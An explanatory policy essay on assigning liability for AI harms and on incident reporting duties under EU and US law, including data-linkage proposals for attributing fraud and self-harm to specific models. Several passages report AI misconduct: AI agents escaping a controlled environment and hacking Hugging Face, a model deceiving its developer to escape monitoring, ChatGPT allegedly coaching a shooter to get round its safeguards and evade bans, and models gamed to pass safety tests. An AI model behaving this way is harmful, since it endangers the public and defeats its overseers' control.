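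The shares are unequal when one failure makes another worse. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) describes work by Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to legal cases in which the damage from each act depends on earlier acts. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a customer's files, causing $60,000 in damage, and the host's faulty backup adds $30,000. The backup would have done no damage without the deletion, so the agent's developer bears the $60,000 and half of the $30,000, or $75,000, and the host bears the remaining $15,000.

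Counting the criminals as contributors changes the result even more. If the fraudsters in the two-model example count as one contributor, without whom there would be no fraud, their share of the 20,000 frauds is about 16,333, and each developer's share drops from 5,000 to about 1,833. Whether a criminal's choice should reduce a company's share is a moral and legal question. According to *Catastrophic Liability*, nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to take adequate security measures. The paper argues that AI companies should likewise stay responsible for misuse of their systems. The comparison fits a hosted model better than a downloadable one, since a developer can't guard copies on other people's computers, although it did choose to release the model.

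### What a claimant has to prove

The United States has little advance regulation of how companies build general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan argues that until this changes, the common law of torts, which includes negligence, will largely govern the models' development.

The law often lets a victim recover damages before anyone has settled the defendants' shares. *Responsibility and blame* gives the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, and each thrower is half responsible. But if Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy under the rule of joint and several liability. Many American states have limited this rule.

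The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Several provisions make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If it fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
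- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is presuming is likely.

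The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. They help a family that knows which chatbot a relative used, but not someone who has only a phishing email and doesn't know whom to sue.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can be injured parties, so a hacked company has no claim of its own. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an earlier print of the same law, exclude purely economic loss, which probably rules out most people who sent money to a fraudster. The recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even when the software runs in the cloud, but also state that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful advice is only information, as developers may argue.

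Under the supply-chain rules, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as a manufacturer. That would probably include a company that strips out a model's refusals and sells the result. The modifying company can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part its changes did not affect. The maker of a defective component, such as a base model, can be liable alongside the business that built it into a product, unless that business's design or instructions caused the defect. People who publish free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a business that builds such software into a commercial product is not.

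If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. That company can then try to recover part of it from the others under national law. A third party's contribution to the damage, such as a hacker's attack, doesn't reduce what the victim can claim.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Socialist group, discuss the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain, among other subjects.

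### Levies, shared funds and common safeguards

Some responses don't require dividing the harm by cause. A government could charge every developer a levy based on its revenue and use the money to compensate victims, or require all developers to adopt the same minimum safeguards. In the fraud example, effective safeguards on both models would prevent 10,000 frauds, and the regulator wouldn't need to know which model any fraudster had used.

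Shared payment has precedents. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1957 American law that caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims should get their money quickly, but an accident could cost far more than the cap. Vermont has passed a "polluter pays" law for climate damage, which Callahan and Mankin describe as an alternative to litigation. The EU directive allows governments to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who can't recover damages from anyone.

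The judges in Sindell's case considered a broader form of shared responsibility, in which every manufacturer could be liable for all the injuries because the whole industry had followed the same safety standard. They rejected it partly because it came from a case about six makers of blasting caps, in which the court had warned that what was fair for five or ten producers might be unfair for a great many. The companies that build the most capable AI models are closer in number to the makers of blasting caps than to the 200 makers of DES, but the group of people and companies that modify and distribute open-weight models is not.

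The main objection to a shared fund is that it weakens each developer's incentive to make its own model safer. Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $100 million a year, and ten developers each pay $10 million into the fund to cover it. One of them could prevent $20 million of the fraud by spending $5 million on better safeguards, but its payment would fall by only $2 million, leaving it $3 million worse off. If it had to pay for all the fraud its model caused, the same safeguards would reduce its payments by $20 million.

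This objection holds only if somebody can work out how much fraud each model caused. It is also weaker where criminals can easily switch models, because a developer that pays only for fraud that would not have happened without its model has little incentive either. The objection is much stronger for harmful medical advice, where substitution matters little and the user usually knows which chatbot gave the advice. A shared fund would therefore make sense for fraud that nobody can trace, and ordinary liability for injuries from an identifiable product.

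A government could also restore some of the incentive by charging developers less if their safeguards perform better in independent tests. Developers might then train their models to do well in those tests without making the models much harder to misuse, so the testers would have to keep up with the methods criminals use.

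## Who holds the data and who must report it

A court or regulator can hold a developer responsible for an injury only if someone links the injury to the developer's product. The records needed to make that link are usually spread among several organisations. The table shows what each one can typically see.

| Party | Requests to the model | User's identity | Model version | The harm | Its size |
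|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, on its own service | Its own account holders, but often not an API customer's users | Yes | Rarely | No |
| API customer | Yes, in its own product | Usually | The version it ordered | Sometimes, through complaints | Rarely |
| Host of open weights | Only if it also runs the model | Paying customers | The file it supplied, not later changes | No | No |
| Social network or other platform | Only those to its own chatbot | Account details | Rarely | Posts and complaints | Views, not losses |
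| Bank or hospital | No | Only if the user is its customer or patient | No | Yes | For its own customers or patients |
| Police or statistics agency | Only from seized devices or court orders | In solved cases | Rarely | If someone reports it | Reported totals |
| Victim | Only if the victim was the user | Only if the victim was the user | The product's name at best | Yes | Their own loss |

No party can see all five things. For self-harm, a developer and a hospital together can see nearly all of them, and they could in principle match their records because the patient is also the chatbot user. In a fraud, the chatbot user is the criminal and the bank's customer is the victim, so the developer's and the bank's records usually have no person in common.

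*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "detection asymmetry" for the split between those who see dangerous requests and those who could assess the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares AI with pesticides, whose harms are so dispersed that reporting them in the United States involves farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies.

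### Reporting duties in Europe and America

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55, in effect since August 2025, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Article 73 applies to AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

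An incident is "serious" under the Act if AI directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 requires a provider to report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

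Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay would matter less for general-purpose chatbots, because most of their uses aren't classed as high-risk and Article 55 has its own timetable.

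The Code of Practice, the voluntary way to comply with Article 55, describes in more detail what developers should do. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and downstream companies a way to report them. They must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, update it every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report covers the chain of events, the harm and the model's involvement, which is far more than a fraud complaint or a death certificate records.

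The deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident. If OpenAI first heard of Adam Raine's death from his parents' lawsuit, a ten-day limit would have started about four months after he died. The institute's comparison of developers, which covers events up to October 2025, found no published framework from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. The companies may have unpublished frameworks, and OpenAI told the institute it had internal protocols for AI safety incidents.

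California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
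- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts California's definition of an incident but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

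| Rule | Who reports | Required link between AI and harm | Are reports public? | Would a diffuse rise in fraud or self-harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model led to the harm, directly or indirectly | No | No, though a single death could |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and in some cases the businesses that use them | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | No | No |
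| SB 53 | Frontier developers | The harm results from one of the listed events, or the model deceives its developer | No, only anonymised summaries | No |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few large frontier developers | As in California | No | No |

Outsiders will learn little from California's reports. The bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, exempts them from the state's public records law. The state's emergency office shares information about the reports with the governor and legislators but may redact it first, according to CalMatters (2025). The office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' legal guide, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

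No authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received under any of these rules. California's first summary may include one, but an anonymised total would do little to help attribute harm to a named developer.

The rules can also miss a dramatic event whose cause is known. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), the state considered the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold, presumably because it injured nobody. California's attorney general instead subpoenaed OpenAI for information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and sued the company in November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

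In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the State of California asked for advice on extending the definition to a range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing. Reporting more losses of control would help with cases like the Hugging Face breach, but it wouldn't make a rise in fraud or self-harm reportable.

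### Harm spread over many incidents

SB 53's thresholds, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, apply to a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in a year, each death would be a separate incident and fall below the threshold. If 200,000 people each lost $10,000 to AI-assisted fraud, the losses would total $2 billion, but each would be counted separately and also fall below the threshold.

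Gomez and colleagues tested this problem by applying their own escalation procedure to ten incidents. They rated five as serious enough to escalate, gave two a lower-level alert and discarded three. The sexualised images from Grok and psychological harm from chatbots qualified for escalation only because the procedure let the researchers group many small harms with a shared cause.

European financial regulation already requires banks and other financial firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause and compare the total with several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses. A similar rule for AI would make some diffuse harms reportable, but somebody would first have to know that the cases had a common cause. If 300 banks each received ten complaints about emails from the same model, none of the banks could tell that the complaints were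 connected.

Grouping also works badly for harm that never stops. Gomez and colleagues observe that if chatbots are always causing psychological harm somewhere, a rule that treats its presence as an incident would be triggered permanently. They propose monitoring whether harm exceeds a tolerated level, as financial firms do with fraud losses. For example, a developer might have to report if the share of self-harm conversations with an undesired reply stayed 25% above its usual level for two weeks. This proposal comes closest to making a diffuse rise in harm reportable, although it measures conversations rather than injuries.

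### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT, and the company had banned the account in June 2025. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had considered contacting the police but had not found the credible and imminent planning its policy required for a referral. The company had therefore held a warning for about eight months that the authorities did not have.

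The reporting rules would not have changed this. Nobody had been hurt when OpenAI banned the account, so a law like the EU's would have had no serious incident to cover, and the case fell far below California's threshold. Gomez and colleagues included it among their ten incidents but discarded it because they considered ChatGPT a possible means of detecting the threat, not one of its causes.

That judgement may no longer hold. Mark Follman's investigation for *Mother Jones*, later published as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026), alleges that the chatbot gave the shooter harmful advice. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says ChatGPT allegedly explained how to get round its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT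 aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), it also gave tips on avoiding another ban. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes an allegation that it gave advice on weapon accessories in the months before the attack.

The Canadian Press notes that the magazine article doesn't describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) that Follman was still waiting for answers from OpenAI in late September. OpenAI also faces several lawsuits over the shooting, so a court may eventually examine the transcripts. If they support the allegations, ChatGPT may have contributed to the attack as well as provided a warning of it. Anyone classifying the case without the transcripts could easily get it wrong.

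Requiring developers to tell the police about more of the threats they detect could produce many reports about people who would never attack anyone. Suppose a developer bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of the users go on to attack someone. If it reports every ban, police receive 10,000 reports for each real attacker. A stricter test might cut the number of reports to 500 but miss one of the two attackers. The other users reported may be novelists, frightened people or teenagers showing off, and a visit from armed police could harm them. Amazon's mass reporting to NCMEC shows the risk of passing on everything that a loose filter catches.

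Police could make such reports more useful by telling the developer which threats turned out to be real. The developer could then measure how often its filter was right, which it can't do from its own logs.

### Complaint forms and the OECD's 29 criteria

Asking complainants which AI product was involved, if any, would be an easy way to improve outcome statistics. This would help most when the victim was the user. A parent who reports dangerous medical advice can usually name the chatbot and may be able to attach the conversation. It would help much less with fraud. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involve an unknown developer. An editor of the database explains that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the press names Facebook's owner but not the tools used to make the scam.

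The form would need an "unknown" option and a second question about how the complainant knows. Otherwise many people would probably write "ChatGPT" by default. Even then, agencies would have to check a sample of answers before publishing totals by company.

More detailed reports could include evidence that complainants don't have. The OECD has proposed 29 criteria for describing an AI incident. Sidhu and colleagues compare them with reporting templates from the European Commission and from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University:

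- The OECD's criteria cover how people were using the system, how independently it acted and whether several systems interacted. They also distinguish a direct cause from a contributing factor.
- The Commission's template asks for a product's identification number and software version, but leaves the cause mostly to open questions and the final report.
- CSET's template asks for more technical documents, and for details such as whether the harm can be remedied and how often it occurs.

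An investigator attributing a harm would need both the Commission's version numbers and the OECD's questions about contributing systems. The dates would also need clearer definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that an incident's "end date" could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and an analyst comparing harm before and after an update has to know which one was recorded.

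Common criteria would make reports from different countries easier to combine, but they wouldn't give anyone new information. A bank that fills in all 29 fields still doesn't know which model wrote an email. Long forms also take time to fill in, and reporters may guess the answers to compulsory questions. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that hard questions, such as the number of users harmed, could be optional or left for a later report.

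### Published rates and shared intelligence

Developers could publish how often their users have conversations related to each type of harm, and how often the model responds badly. Analysts could then calculate rates for each developer instead of applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. But the few published figures aren't comparable. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of mental-health emergencies such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations it studied, and found that the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues note that these categories overlap but differ, and that both figures come from one-off studies.

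Publication can also penalise a developer for looking carefully. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 dangerous conversations per million, but developer A's classifier detects 80% of them and developer B's only 20%:

- A publishes 800 per million
- B publishes 200 per million

Suppose developers A and B handle the same number of conversations. A's classifier detects 80% of the harmful ones and A reports 800, while B's detects 20% and B reports 200. A looks four times as dangerous, although the true rates are the same. To correct this, an independent tester could run both classifiers on the same hidden set of conversations and publish their detection rates. Dividing each developer's count by its detection rate gives 1,000 harmful conversations for both. False alarms would need a similar correction, and the hidden conversations would have to resemble real ones.

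Developers could also share more evidence about users who move between models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute, it covers flaws in AI systems, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities, but only those that relate to national security and public safety. It probably does not cover ordinary consumer fraud, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

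Wider sharing would have drawbacks. A company that wrongly labels someone a fraudster could get that person banned from every major chatbot at once. Competitors would also have to avoid exchanging commercial secrets. Sharing between developers can reveal only what at least one of them can see. For example, intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors identified a group of Russian influence operations, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that combining all the developers' data would not have exposed the pattern.

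### Linking logs to hospital and crime records

None of these measures would show whether a conversation led to an injury. For that, someone would have to link a developer's logs to health or crime records. A privacy-preserving study of self-harm could work like this:

1. The developer and a health agency each turn identifying details, such as an email address and date of birth, into codes with the same secret key.
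2. An independent body receives the codes, along with the model version each person used and the dates of any hospital admissions. It gets no names or transcripts.
3. The independent body matches the codes and publishes only totals, leaving out any small enough to identify someone.

The matching would be imperfect, because people use several email addresses and give false birth dates. Suppose two equally large groups of users had 200 and 160 admissions, and the second group had a new safeguard that accounts for the 20% reduction. If the study matches 60% of the people in each group, it finds 120 and 96 admissions, which is still a 20% reduction. But if it matches 60% of the first group and 75% of the second, because the developer had begun to verify phone numbers, it finds 120 admissions in each and the safeguard appears to have had no effect.

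The privacy objection is serious because the study would link people's most private conversations to their medical records. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after names are replaced or data is grouped into totals. Users who knew about the link might also stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it would have directed to help. Asking for consent reduces the ethical problem, but the people who agree may differ from those who refuse. Where possible, a region-by-region rollout avoids linking individuals' conversations to their medical records.

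For fraud, investigators could match details of the crime instead of matching people. A fraudster may type a fake company's web address or phone number into a chatbot, and the same detail may appear in a victim's complaint. Police could send developers a coded list of these details and ask only how many appear in their logs. Simple coding wouldn't protect phone numbers, because anyone who knows the method can code every possible number and compare the results with the list. Police and developers would need a secret key or a cryptographic method that reveals only the matches. Matching would still miss fraudsters who left those details out of their prompts.

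### API customers and outside researchers

Article 55 applies to the developers of general-purpose models but not to the businesses that build products on them. A law could require these API customers to keep a request number and model version with each conversation, so that investigators could match their logs to the developer's. It could also require them to pass complaints of serious harm to the developer.

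Reports from people are useful even where automatic monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what happened. The main objection to a duty to store conversations is that a two-person company may struggle to afford secure storage for sensitive ones, and every extra copy is another target for hackers. Limiting the duty to products with many users or obvious risks would reduce the burden, but it would leave small products uncovered and wouldn't help with stolen API keys or dishonest resellers.

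Outside researchers could check what developers say about their own data. A developer could let approved researchers run an analysis on its systems and take away only the totals, so that conversations never leave the company. The developer shouldn't be able to choose which researchers to admit or veto results it dislikes. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since created a framework for independent verification organisations, and must publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027. If their remit allowed it, those organisations could measure how well developers' classifiers detect harm.

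### The incentive not to look

A developer that searches hard for harm creates evidence that the people harmed can use in court, and learning of an incident can start a reporting deadline. A competitor that searches less carefully has fewer incidents to report. Penalties for failing to report don't remove this disincentive to search, because a company can't report incidents it never detected.

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that systems rarely aim at both learning and accountability, since fines discourage people from reporting mistakes. American aviation separates the two goals. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while NASA runs the voluntary reporting system and can offer anonymity and some protection from liability. Reporting for AI could work the same way, with a voluntary system that collected near misses and a regulator that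 required reports of serious harm.

A drawback of confidentiality is that a bereaved family may need the evidence that a developer was encouraged to disclose in private. One compromise would be to protect the report itself but not the underlying logs, so that filing a report wouldn't create new evidence against the developer and the existing evidence would remain available. Regulators could also require a minimum level of monitoring, so that a developer that failed to look for harm would be in breach. More monitoring would mean more surveillance of people who have done nothing wrong, so the requirement should cover a short list of severe harms and limit how long companies keep the data.

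A month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A rule that also applied to OpenAI's competitors would at least remove the disadvantage of being the only company to report.

### What remains hidden with open weights

Most of these proposals would achieve very little for open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because there is no central log to link to hospital records and no company can publish usage rates. A download count doesn't help much, since one copy may sit unused while another is used to write a million emails. Article 55 still applies to a developer that releases the weights of a model with systemic risk, but it can report only what it learns from the press, researchers or complaints.

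Regulators could give companies that run open-weight models for paying customers the same duties as other providers to keep records and report serious harm, since these companies can see their customers' requests. But fraudsters could switch to a host in another country or run the models on their own machines, so the companies that complied would mainly have records of less determined criminals.

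Police could also record which model files they find on seized computers. If they found open-weight models on 60 of 400 fraudsters' computers, they would know that 15% of those fraudsters had such a model. Without saved prompts or other traces, they wouldn't know how many had used it for fraud, and the share with a model might be quite different among fraudsters who were never caught. If a fraudster runs a modified model at home and deletes the files, none of the proposals here would give investigators the prompts.
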